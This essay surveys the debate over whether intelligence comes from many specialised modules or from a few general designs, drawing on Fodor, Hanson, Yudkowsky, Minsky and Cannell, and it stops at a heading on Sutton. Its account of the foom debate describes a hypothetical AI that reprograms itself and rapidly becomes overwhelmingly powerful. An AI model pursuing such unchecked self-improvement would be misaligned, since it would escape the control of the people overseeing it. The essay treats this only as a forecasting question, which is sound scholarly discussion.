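# Specialised modules and architecture as sources of intelligence in brains, software and AI

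## What modules and architecture are, and how the question arose

Brains, computer programs and AI systems all consist of parts, many of which do only one kind of work. For example, one region of the human brain responds mostly to faces, and one piece of a spreadsheet program only sorts. Researchers in several fields disagree about how much of a system's intelligence comes from these specialised parts and how much comes from its architecture, which means, roughly, its overall design. Intelligence here means the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the main parties to the dispute, defined it this way on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2014.

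One way to improve a mind is to redesign it, changing how it learns or how its parts work together. Another is to keep the design and give the mind more specialised parts, and better ones. Hanson expects more from better parts, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky more from a better design. They argued the point over several years in exchanges that make up the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The philosopher Jerry Fodor's view fits neither camp neatly, because he held that specialised parts carry out perception but not reasoning.

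Both of the key words cause trouble, because people use each of them for several different things.

### Four meanings of "module"

In the broad sense, a module is a part of a larger system that does a limited kind of work and that people can study or change largely apart from the rest. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines modularity as the extent to which one can break a system into interacting modules and understand each separately. Many of the modules in this dispute are also "not fully general", meaning that they serve many tasks but not all. For example, a sorting routine is useful in payroll software and search engines but not for translating a poem.

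Beyond that, usage varies. The strictest use comes from Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, which lists nine features that mental faculties such as those for seeing shapes, parsing sentences and recognising voices tend to have. They deal with one subject matter, run whether or not the person wants them to, finish within about half a second and give fairly simple outputs. Their intermediate steps are inaccessible to consciousness. They have their own circuitry in the brain, break down in characteristic ways and develop on a regular schedule in childhood. The ninth feature is encapsulation, which means that a faculty cannot access information held elsewhere in the mind while it is working. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing inwards on one and outwards on the other. The lines still look unequal after you have measured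 them and know that they match.

For Fodor, a faculty counts as a module if it has most of the nine features to a fair degree. The features are not equally important, and encapsulation is more or less essential, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). Later writers often treated the list as a checklist. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), the psychologists Barrett and Kurzban point out that Fodor warned against this and wanted modularity to be a matter of degree.

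Neuroscientists often use "module" in a weaker sense, to mean a functionally specialised brain region, which responds to one kind of task, and is needed for it, much more than for others. Brain imaging can show that a region responds to a task, and the effects of damage can show that a person needs the region to do it. A module in this sense doesn't have to be inborn or cut off from information elsewhere in the brain. Some theorists of the mind have relaxed their definitions in a similar way. Peter Carruthers, who thinks the mind is modular all the way up to planning and decision making, dropped Fodor's strict encapsulation as a general requirement, and Barrett and Kurzban count any functionally specialised mechanism as a module.

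In the study of networks, a module is a group of units with many connections among themselves and few to anything outside, regardless of what the group does. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, found no settled meaning of a neural module in AI research and chose a similar definition, describing it as a building block of neurons with sparse connections to the neurons around it. Some of the systems they review repeat a single such block many times, and each copy can take on different roles depending on its inputs. A module in this sense therefore need not start out with a speciality.

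Programmers use "module" in a fourth sense, to mean a unit of code with an interface, which is the fixed set of requests that other code may make of it and the form of the answers. Squishy Computer's *Where to draw the line?* quotes a well-known rule for drawing the boundaries, which the computer scientist David Parnas gave in 1972. Under this rule, programmers list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then give each one a module that hides it from the others. A programmer can then replace the sorting method inside a sorting routine without changing any other part of the program, provided the interface stays the same.

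Parnas's rule limits what the rest of the system can see of a module's insides, while Fodor's encapsulation limits what information gets into the module. The rule is closer to another item on Fodor's list, the closing of intermediate steps to consciousness. A software module could consult every database in a company and still hide its workings completely, so it would satisfy Parnas's rule without being encapsulated in Fodor's sense.

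Face recognition is a good test of all four. There is a strong case that it depends on a specialised region. After brain damage, some people lose the ability to recognise faces (prosopagnosia) while the rest of their thinking stays normal, and researchers have proposed that an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, is specialised for this task. But the same area also helps people perceive cars and birds, so its specialisation is partial.

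By Fodor's standard, the case for a face module is more mixed. Bryson's *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience* describes an experiment, published in 1993, in which Tanaka and Farah split photographs of famous faces down the middle and shifted one half slightly. Viewers could plainly see that each picture was a single skewed face, yet they recognised it more slowly and less accurately. A follower of Fodor would explain that the altered picture no longer triggers the face module, as expected of an automatic, specialised faculty. But Bryson also describes how much the skill depends on experience, which is hard to reconcile with a faculty that develops on an inborn schedule. Children go by glasses and hairstyles, adults often have trouble with faces from less familiar races, and farmers can learn to tell individual animals apart by their faces.

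Encapsulation is in doubt as well. Levin and Banaji found in 2006 that people's reports of a face's skin tone varied with the racial category they put it in, even when the images were equally bright. One interpretation is that belief alters what people see. Sceptics reply that such experiments may measure what people judge after seeing the picture. If belief does alter what people see, face perception is specialised but not encapsulated, so many neuroscientists would still call it a module, though it would be a doubtful one by Fodor's criteria.

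None of this shows whether the face area is a cluster, because that depends on its wiring. A region could respond to almost nothing but faces and still have as many connections to other regions as within itself. In software, a module is defined by its interface. When a banking app checks whether a phone's owner is looking at the screen, it sends a request to the phone's face-recognition software, which returns a yes or a no. That interface is enough to make the face-recognition software a module, however it works inside.

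### Neural networks, training and transformers

What usually goes on inside is a neural network, and much of the evidence about architecture concerns these, so a few terms are necessary.

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the results and applies a rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. With this rule, a unit with weights of 0.5 and −1 that receives the inputs 2 and 3 computes 1 − 3 = −2 and passes on 0. One unit can do very little, but a network of millions can turn the brightness values of a photograph into the name of the person in it.

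The network's parameters are its weights and a few other adjustable numbers of the same kind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of parameters or more, and nobody sets them by hand.

Training sets the network's parameters. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would have reduced the error. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the directions that reduce the error, and repeats the process with more examples. The first and longest stage of training a language model uses ordinary text, and the target is the next fragment of that text.

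A transformer is a type of neural network that researchers at Google published in 2017 and that most large language models use. It represents each fragment of a text as a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention computes how relevant the other fragments are to a given one and mixes in information from them accordingly. A small network then processes each fragment's list separately. Engineers stack dozens of these layers. Nothing in the design is specific to grammar, chess or French, so a transformer that can handle any of these learned to do so in training.

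### Two meanings of "architecture"

An engineer who talks about a transformer architecture means the learner's architecture, which is the design fixed before a system begins training. A neuroscientist who talks about the architecture of the adult brain, or a programmer who talks about the architecture of an operating system, means the organisation of the parts, which is how the parts of a finished system are divided, connected and coordinated.

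A learner's architecture and the organisation of the finished system can vary separately. Suppose engineers train two identical transformers, one on records of chess games and the other on French novels. Both learners have the same architecture, but after training their parameters will differ almost everywhere, and their internal division of labour may differ too. Ordinary software, which programmers write line by line, has no learner, so only the organisation of its parts is in question. The two senses overlap when a designer builds separate components into a network before training, since that choice also shapes the finished system.

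A simple learner may produce a complicated mind. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, recorded this possibility in its notes of a conversation with Hanson. An extremely capable AI might end up quite complicated, even if a relatively small set of learning algorithms or architectures had produced all the complication. A person who found thousands of intricate parts in such a system would learn something about its organisation but very little about how elaborate the learner was.

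### Architecture and content

Hanson contrasts architecture with content. In a December 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, he quoted a 1993 paper by Guha and Douglas Lenat about Cyc, Lenat's long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Guha and Lenat called content the bottleneck in achieving AI and dismissed architecture, implementation and representation as "empty AIR", from the initials of the three words.

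Six days later Hanson defined a system's content as its small modular features and its architecture as its most important, least modular features. He explained in a comment that content includes more than facts such as the name of the French capital. It includes anything within an architecture that helps it direct attention well, such as a human baby's inborn expectations about which patterns to look for.

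The definition is awkward to apply. If architecture is by definition made up of the most important features, its individual features can hardly be unimportant, so the claim that content matters more must mean that many small things together outweigh a few large ones. The definition also fails to classify some features as either architecture or content. For example, a one-line change to a training program may be very easy to separate from everything else and still have very large effects.

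An early objection came from Marcello, a commenter on Overcoming Bias, who doubted that information could count as knowledge without an architecture able to use it. He compared such information to a dollar bill on an island where no one has ever seen money. A book of Go problems could make a person a strong amateur, he wrote, but no program of the time could play at that level, even though programmers had the same books. He thought the hard part was processing the information, and that an AI's architecture was the way it did this. Hanson accepted that AIs able to use Cyc might have to share some basic features with it and with people, but did not think this hurt his case.

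Issawiki's *Architecture*, one reader's notes on the debate, puts it more bluntly: "I'm honestly not sure I can distinguish these two very well". The notes raise the question of where to put progress from more computing power or from larger and better collections of data, and of how to classify a simple learning algorithm that becomes clever only after long contact with the world. They suggest separating the top-level algorithm from whatever it discovers, which is close to the distinction between the learner's architecture and the finished system. The top level might be simple and very important, while the level below is "basically lots and lots of content". In that case, Hanson and Yudkowsky could each have been right about a different level.

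In 2011 Hanson conceded to Yudkowsky that the boundary between content and architecture is not fixed. He granted that a human head could hold much more than it does and become vastly more powerful as a result. He would call most of the additions content and Yudkowsky might call them architecture, but he said the difference more or less disappears once there are a million little pieces. He wanted to know whether just one or two additions could increase its power as much.

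### The debate of 2008 to 2011

That exchange was part of an argument about how fast AI would progress and where, and the nature of intelligence came up only through those questions. The argument began in November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky then shared. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied how to make advanced AI safe. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would have almost no precedent, among other things. They disagreed about the chance of "foom", in which a single AI, programmed by hand, goes suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent, according to Kaj Sotala's summary in the published volume.

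On 29 June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and described a scenario he called "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team combines published insights with some deep ones of its own to build an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and the AI improves from there. The audience vote went from 45 for and 40 against to 32 for and 33 against, with many more undecided.

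Architecture became part of the debate because of a question Hanson raised near the end of the 2008 exchange. If a large community of AI developers kept to common standards and shared their work, and AIs improved mostly by accumulating content, the whole industry might grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project could pull far ahead of the others. If instead a few architectural insights brought enormous gains, a team that found one might build an AI that was better than all its rivals together at finding the next, and so on. Hanson suspected that the whole dispute depended on how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people could find insights into it. He added in 2011 that the raw speed of computer chips did not count here, because every competing team would have it.

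The two questions are less closely linked than this suggests. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky separated the question of whether a far better design for a mind exists from the question of whether a single group would get it first. If powerful insights leaked within weeks, no group would pull far ahead. He had also described routes to a sudden jump that depended on an AI acquiring much more hardware. So a person can agree with Yudkowsky on architecture and with Hanson on the basement scenario, and evidence about what makes minds capable is useful however AI progress turns out to be distributed.

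In 2008 and 2011 the contrast was mostly between architecture and content. By 2014 Hanson was writing about modules, in the post that defined intelligence as an average over tasks. He used the word for both the evolved contents of brains and the libraries of code that programmers have built up over decades. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a later phrasing, that the key to intelligence is having many "not-fully-general tools". His modules must be useful for a range of tasks and open to improvement one at a time, but they need not be encapsulated, inborn or confined to one place in the brain. His sense of the word is therefore closest to the programmer's.

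## The view that intelligence is a large stock of good modules

Hanson gave this view its fullest statement in 2014, in a blog post on why he still doubted that one AI project could overtake the rest of the world within weeks. He did not number his steps, but they amount to the following argument:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. Most mental tasks use many modules.
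3. Humans do these tasks well because evolution has filled their brains with useful, well-honed modules.
4. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks therefore probably needs thousands of good modules.
5. In most big systems, overall architecture matters much less than getting a lot of detail right.

Conclusion: there is no single place to improve intelligence, so a mind becomes much smarter only by gaining many better modules.

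Hanson illustrated the conclusion with a person in the year 1000 who has heard that something called "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and brandishing it in the town square. Industry took thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places, and Hanson expected superintelligence to be similar. To out-innovate everyone else, a project would need better versions of thousands of modules, which he thought was far more innovation than a project the size of the one that built the first nuclear weapons could produce.

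When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2011, Hanson compared intelligence to the "betterness" of New York City, which lies in thousands of little things. Yudkowsky replied that it was more like a car, a machine with a function. Defining intelligence as an average doesn't decide between them, because a car's speed over a hundred journeys is also an average, and a better engine raises its speed on every journey. To rule out something like an engine, Hanson needs the claim that architecture matters much less than detail, so his argument depends mostly on his evidence for that claim.

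### Hanson's evidence that detail matters more

Some of the evidence comes from Hanson's nine years as an AI researcher, ending in the early 1990s, during which he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that researchers' papers would include a box diagram of a system's architecture, but that the good systems were good because people had done a lot of work to make the whole thing run. His experience covers only the designs that people had thought of by then and could run on the computers of the time.

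He told the audience in 2011 that what matters for a mind is having "lots of good, powerful stuff in it", meaning knowledge, routines and strategies. He said a planner could lay out a new city in the desert with better roads, pipes and subways than New York's, but few people would move there. New York works, he argued, because many people are already there doing many specific things.

A few days after the debate he listed more general reasons. Research on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that the rarer, broader ones usually need many small ones to support them. Older AI researchers tend to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of earlier ones. Most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. The point about hardware is a problem for both sides, because if an old method starts working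 once computers are cheap enough, neither its architecture nor a shortage of well-honed modules was holding it back.

By 2019 he had extended the argument to tools of every kind. He told AI Impacts that in schools, jobs, firms and nations, most of the value lies in many specific tools and relatively little in the most general ones. He said the values follow a power law, in which a few are very large and a great many are small.

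A power law in the value of tools does not by itself support Hanson's view that intelligence is a large stock of good modules. Imagine 1,000 tools ranked from most to least valuable. If value falls with the square root of the rank, so that the hundredth tool is worth a tenth as much as the first, the top ten supply about 8 per cent of the total. If it falls with the square of the rank, the top ten supply about 94 per cent. Both are power laws, but only the flatter one spreads most of the value across many tools. Hanson expects something like the flatter one because the most-cited academic papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, in mathematics as much as in any other field. Citations are a rough measure of an idea's value, partly because researchers stop citing an idea once everybody uses it.

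### Why he expects no simple theory of intelligence

*Irreducible Detail*, a second post from 2014, is Hanson's response to the possibility that a few powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered. It begins with fields where good general theories imply that much will stay unpredictable. Thermodynamics implies that exact knowledge of a physical system's state is very hard to obtain. Finance theory implies that few people can often predict the returns on particular assets, since the ability would be worth so much. Codebreakers have no general method for all codes and must learn specific things about each kind. Hanson gives similar accounts of innovation and ecosystems, then includes intelligence among these fields.

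In his account, good modules depend on facts about the world that could have been different. For example, a face-recognition module can rely on the fact that faces have two eyes above a mouth, so it works very well in this universe but would be useless in one without faces. He also thought that competing software firms, which are always looking for better modules, had already made the cheap improvements, and that most of the remaining ones would cost more than they would earn.

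A commenter objected that the list mixes two kinds of case. Thermodynamics sets a fixed limit, whereas markets and codes stay unpredictable because people change what they do in response to every new theory. Intelligence doesn't obviously fit either kind. Unlike markets and codes, faces and French grammar don't change because a system has learned them.

Hanson has also explained how a brain could look simple and still be full of detail. Most programs spend most of their time in a few lines of code, he told AI Impacts. A brain runs its parts in parallel, so the equivalent of those few lines would take up most of its volume. A neuroscientist might therefore understand 90 per cent of the brain's volume as one simple structure and still understand very little of what it does, because the equivalent of the other 100,000 lines would be in the remaining 10 per cent. This is a good reason not to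 judge complexity by eye, but it also makes the view harder to refute, since no amount of visible uniformity would count against it.

### Cyc as the test case

If content is what matters, the obvious project is to collect it, and Cyc was the largest attempt to do so by hand. Lenat started Cyc after building Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb. Eurisko made some progress in improving itself, then stalled. According to Hanson and Yudkowsky, Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge, and that people would have to type in knowledge until a system had enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself.

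Hanson found this view plausible in 2008 and admired the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of what Cyc's staff had collected. He accepted that other architectures might work better, but he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, includes this endorsement of Cyc.

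Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc could perhaps still count and check simple logic, but its statements about Paris would be strings of tokens tied to nothing in the world. Hanson replied that this was a bad test of knowledge, because the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. His objection is reasonable, but a person who lost all their words could still find the way home, and Cyc had no equivalent ability.

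By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc had a lot of content and still did not learn fast. He suggested that it might need more, or that Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format. Blaming the format concedes the most, because format is representation, the R in the "empty AIR" that Guha and Lenat had dismissed. If the same facts are useless in one format and powerful in another, then content alone does not produce intelligence.

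### Physics without a physics module

Evolution cannot have given people modules for theoretical physics, chemistry or computer programming, because their ancestors never did any of these. Critics of Hanson conclude that humans must have some more general ability that lets them do all three.

Defenders of modules answer that a set of specialised modules can be general in the way a carpenter's toolbox is. A saw, a drill and a screwdriver each do one narrow job, but those jobs come up in many projects, so a carpenter can build wardrobes and chests of drawers without a special tool for each. Together, the tools cover most of the jobs a carpenter faces. In the same way, a physicist may work out the path of a comet with modules for picturing space, handling quantities, following language and remembering procedures, none of which evolved for comets.

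In Hanson's version of this view, a module need not be inborn. He thinks human modules differ from those of other primates mainly in letting people pass innovations on to each other. A physics student learns algebra and calculus from teachers, and these are tools in the same sense as inherited modules.

A finite set of modules can cope with tasks nobody planned for because the modules can be combined in so many ways. There are about 260 sextillion ways (26 followed by 22 zeros) to choose ten modules from a thousand, even before considering the order in which to use them. But nearly all of those combinations are useless for any given task, and something has to find one of the few that work. In a workshop, the carpenter chooses the tools. The toolbox reply shows that people could do physics without a physics module, but it leaves open whether more modules or something general makes that choice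 in the mind.

### Minsky's society of agents

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, tried to explain the mind without an intelligent controller. He described it as made of parts called agents, each so simple that it needs no mind of its own. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder switches on other agents that start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds a block switches on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. None of these agents can build a tower alone, and Builder only switches on others. Minsky wrote that the power of intelligence "stems from our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

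Hanson could have written that sentence, but Minsky gave much more weight to management. Under a principle he named after his colleague Seymour Papert, some of the most crucial steps in mental growth come from new ways of administering what a person already knows. His main example was an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget. When an adult pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, young children say there is now more water, while older children say the amount is the same. In Minsky's explanation, the older child still has the agent that judges by height, but has also gained a manager that overrules it when height and width suggest different answers. If he was right, a child can become noticeably smarter through a change in how existing skills work together, with hardly any new low-level skills.

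### Massive modularity

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reached a similar conclusion from biology. In their view, called massive modularity, natural selection equipped the mind with hundreds or thousands of specialised mechanisms for problems that hunter-gatherers faced repeatedly, such as choosing a mate, avoiding poisonous food and spotting cheats.

*Origins of Domain Specificity* (1994) argued that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not have kept human ancestors alive. Success means different things for different problems, so no single standard would work for choosing both food and mates. Some things are also impossible to learn in one lifetime, such as whether helping a cousin spreads a person's own genes, which becomes clear only over many generations.

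Cosmides and Tooby's best-known argument is that a general problem-solver faces too many possibilities. If an animal can do any of 100 things each minute, it has 10,000 possible courses of action over two minutes, a million over three, and 10^120 over an hour. It cannot consider them all, so something must rule out nearly every option in advance. They thought only mechanisms with built-in knowledge of a particular kind of problem could do this.

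The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. A learner can avoid trying everything without knowing anything about mates or poison. A program that trains a neural network, for example, never has to test every possible setting of the parameters. The argument shows that every workable learner needs some way of narrowing its search, but one way might work for many subjects. In 1998 the philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out that the specialisation could also lie in bodies of knowledge that a general reasoning mechanism draws on, much as one reader can use a whole library.

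Cosmides and Tooby also had experimental evidence from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to turn over only the cards that could disprove the rule. The answer is E and 7, and usually fewer than a quarter of people get it. When the rule is instead that people must meet a requirement to take a benefit, such as being old enough to drink beer, around three quarters pick the right cards. Cosmides proposed that the second version activates a mechanism for detecting cheats.

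Many researchers have reproduced this large effect, but its cause is disputed. In 1995 Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto found that people also scored well on rules that had nothing to do with cheating when the wording and circumstances made the relevant cards stand out. The results therefore show that people reason much better about some contents than others, but they are weaker evidence that humans evolved a separate mechanism for detecting cheats.

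Hanson's view does not depend on massive modularity, since his modules need not be inborn or encapsulated. But he also can't simply cite massive modularity as support for his claim that architecture matters little, because Cosmides and Tooby never claimed that. When they write about the architecture of the mind, they usually mean the evolved collection of mechanisms, much of which Hanson would call content.

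### Whether many modules make architecture unimportant

A mind's architecture can matter a lot even if the mind has thousands of modules. Suppose a mind has 1,000 equally useful modules. Making one of them 10 per cent better raises the average by only 0.01 per cent, but a change in organisation that got 10 per cent more out of every module would do as much good as improving all of them by 10 per cent. Having many modules makes each one less important, but not necessarily the things they share. Organisation may even matter more as modules are added, because 10 modules form 45 pairs that might need to work together and 1,000 modules form 499,500.

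In a 2010 post in the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson himself compared minds to cities and argued that both improve best by gradual steps, because nobody knows enough to redesign so many interdependent parts at once. This interdependence is a good reason to distrust grand redesigns, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of modules that people can improve one at a time. It also implies that a badly organised mind would work badly however good its parts were.

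The argument is easier to defend if it covers only workable designs, as Hanson's wording allows. He claimed that no architecture did hugely better than other *reasonable* ones. Once a field has discarded the designs that fail, the rest might differ little, and most further gains would then come from detail. In a 2017 exchange about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, he added that architecture can matter a lot for a simple tool and that his claim was about complex systems built from many tools. Both qualifications are sensible, but they make the argument's step about architecture an empirical claim, which counting modules cannot establish.

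Hanson has said that researchers could test this view by building systems with different architectures, putting different amounts of effort into filling in the details of each, and measuring how much each factor contributes. Architecture might make a difference of 1 per cent, 10 per cent, a factor of two or a factor of 100, he told AI Impacts, and "that's really what we're arguing about". A gain of 10 per cent would be useful but would barely affect when powerful AI arrives, whereas a factor of 100 could put one team far ahead of the rest. He said the most obvious thing that could change his mind would be sudden innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

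The learner's architecture raises a problem separate from how the parts are organised. Yudkowsky argued to Hanson in 2011 that showing a mind needs a lot of content is not enough, because there must also be no "master trick" for producing content. A system that learns French from ordinary text learns thousands of irregular details that no theory could have predicted, but its designers did not have to supply any of them. If one learning method could fill a mind with good modules, improving that single method would improve intelligence, and Hanson's conclusion would be false even if a finished mind contained thousands of modules.

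Hanson replied that learning is itself a collection of skills, so a project would have to improve at hundreds of specific kinds of learning to become much better at learning in general. He also doubts that there is much useful theory still to find about learning or innovation as such. His whole case depends on this reply, but he has given less evidence for it than for his claims about cities, tools and software.

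### Hanson on language models

Large language models challenge that reply, because one training method gives them skills in translation, programming and law without a separate project for each. Hanson restated his position in *AI Risk Again* in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, though the post does not mention modules. He noted that impressive demonstrations had set off bursts of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s, and that the predicted explosion had never come. He thought the new chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents that people feared.

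Four days later he added a note about the suggestion that models trained to predict the next piece of text could equal or surpass humans, given enough data and hardware. He neither accepted nor rejected this, but said it would not be enough for foom, because a system would also need to be very good at designing and testing alternative architectures. That is a reasonable point about foom. But a model that reached human level this way would be serious evidence against his account of intelligence, since more data, more hardware or a better learner would have improved thousands of skills at once.

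In July 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the dangers of AI. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe at around 50 per cent and Hanson's at below 1 per cent. Hanson had evidently not changed his mind much about the danger. He could have given up his view of modules and still think a catastrophe unlikely, but there is no sign in the 2023 post or in Shapira's summary that he has.

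His forecasts have done worse. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several, partly because he expected progress to come in many small pieces. AI has since advanced much faster. This counts against the expectation that people would have to find and improve modules one at a time. It doesn't refute the idea that minds contain thousands of modules, because training might produce that many.

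## The view that a few general designs matter most

If one training method can produce thousands of skills, improving the method may help more than improving any one skill. Hanson's critics mostly agree on this, but they disagree about what a good method requires. Yudkowsky expected it to require a few deep insights that nobody had yet had. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, thinks evolution produced a good general method long ago and that the human brain uses it. The AI researcher Richard Sutton thinks the method can be fairly simple, provided it keeps improving as computers get faster.

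### Yudkowsky's deep insights

Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* lists algebra and calculus among his examples. An insight into how to learn or search would help with almost anything a mind works on, and Yudkowsky thought architecture consisted mostly of insights like that.

He took evolution as a model. Natural selection is a very simple process, yet it produced trees, butterflies and people. Only a few changes in the history of life, such as the bundling of genes and their random reshuffling through sex, made the process itself much better at finding new designs. A search process can therefore stay simple while its products become very complicated, and one change to the process can affect every product that comes after it.

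In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky guessed that building a mind would take about ten more insights, "definitely not one, not a thousand". He based this on how much an encyclopedia of cognitive science left unexplained, using Judea Pearl's work on causality as his measure of one insight, and admitted that the estimate was mostly intuition. The key question in Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* is also how "chunky and powerful" the missing insights are.

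Yudkowsky also made a more concrete argument, based on the size of the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, and he thought at least 90 per cent of it was junk. That would leave at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body, so he concluded that the brain's design must be simpler than Windows Vista.

This is a sensible limit on how much of the mind can be inborn, but it leaves plenty of room for modules. If only a tenth of the 75 megabytes describes the brain, that is enough for 1,000 modules with about three pages of instructions each. A file's size also doesn't show how many ideas it contains. One reader of the transcript pointed out that a megabyte could contain a thousand deep insights, while a far larger file might contain ten insights and many descriptions of screws and bolts.

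Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares people with chimpanzees. The two species' brains have almost the same areas, and their ancestors separated only about 5 million years ago, which he considered too short a time for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Yet only people do science. If a small change in design had such a large effect in apes, a few final changes might have a similarly large effect in an AI. Yudkowsky accepted that this argument was only suggestive.

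One weakness of the argument is that the facts that make the change look small also make it hard to call it a change of design. According to Yudkowsky's figures, which Sotala reports, the human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. A larger brain built to the same plan would count as more hardware rather than a new design. Yudkowsky thinks most of the gain came from better "software", the word used in the outline in *New report*, but the similarity of the brains cannot establish that. Hanson has a third explanation, in which a single change let people pass on what they learned, and the knowledge they accumulated produced the rest of the gain.

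### Where Yudkowsky agrees with Hanson

Even so, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and blamed the earlier failures of AI on the search for a single essence. He called this habit "physics envy", because physicists do find single equations that explain many things. He quoted Cosmides and Tooby with approval and described the mind as a system of many specialised subsystems on five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

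Hanson could accept much of this, but he and Yudkowsky differ on how the parts of a mind depend on each other. Hanson's modules are like tools, and a mind with one tool fewer is slightly less useful. Yudkowsky compared his subsystems to organs, such as the heart, which a person cannot live without. If minds are like that, an AI could have most of the necessary parts and still be nearly useless, then become far more capable when its designers supply the last one.

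A system with many parts can also depend on only a few insights. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives the example of rockets, which are very complicated but which engineers can steer using a few basic principles. So when Yudkowsky said "ten insights" and Hanson said "thousands of modules", they were partly counting different things.

### The brain as one general learner

Cannell's view is simpler than Yudkowsky's. It starts from the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which people use for seeing, hearing, language and planning. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of one basic circuit repeated many times. On this proposal, the patches that handle sight and sound have much the same internal wiring, and they do different jobs mainly because they receive signals from different places.

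Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, extended this into a theory of the whole mind. A universal learning machine starts with a rough initial layout, a system of rewards and a general method of learning, and acquires everything else from experience. Cannell allows for a small library of simple inborn circuits, but thinks that people learn all their significant mental procedures. He contrasts this with massive modularity. Both theories predict that an adult brain will have specialised parts, but they differ on whether learning or evolution produced the specialisation.

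Arithmetic gives Cannell's view some support. The human genome holds 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons. That is only one bit for about every 17,000 connections, so the genome cannot list them individually. Cannell argues that a genome can specify the wiring of a very small brain neuron by neuron, but must use general rules to build whole regions of a large one. The main visual area contains about 200 million neurons, and he sees no reason why it would need more elaborate instructions than a much smaller area.

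Cannell also answers the problem of the carpenter's toolbox, that something must choose which tools to use. He proposes that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, make this choice. In his simplified model, 100 modules have 10,000 possible links, and the basal ganglia learn which links to open for the task at hand. Cannell says it is unclear whether the brain works quite this way. If it does something similar, the choice of modules is also learned.

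Cannell thinks experiments in which one part of the cortex takes over another's work are decisive evidence against inborn modules in the cortex. A critical commenter replied that specialised regions are in much the same places in everyone and that damage to them causes specific disabilities. Cannell answered that damage to a computer also damages the software on it, so the effects of injury are compatible with either theory. This explains the disabilities but not the consistent locations, which he would have to explain by the layout of the incoming nerves. That layout is inborn even in his theory.

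The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that neural networks at the time needed enormous sets of examples to recognise objects or translate text, while people need far fewer. This suggests that people begin life with more built in. Cannell accepts that every practical learner needs some starting assumptions, but he thinks the success of neural networks shows that "just a little" is enough. The idea of one repeated circuit is also a simplification. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) emphasises the brain's many kinds of cell and the complexity of its networks.

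Although Cannell thinks a general design makes intelligence possible, he sides with Hanson because he doesn't expect further improvements to the design to add much. If the brain's method of learning is already universal, there may be little left to gain from a better one, and future AIs will owe most of their ability to what they have learned and to the hardware they run on. Yudkowsky's argument requires both that general designs matter most and that much better ones remain to be found.

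### Sutton's bitter lesson

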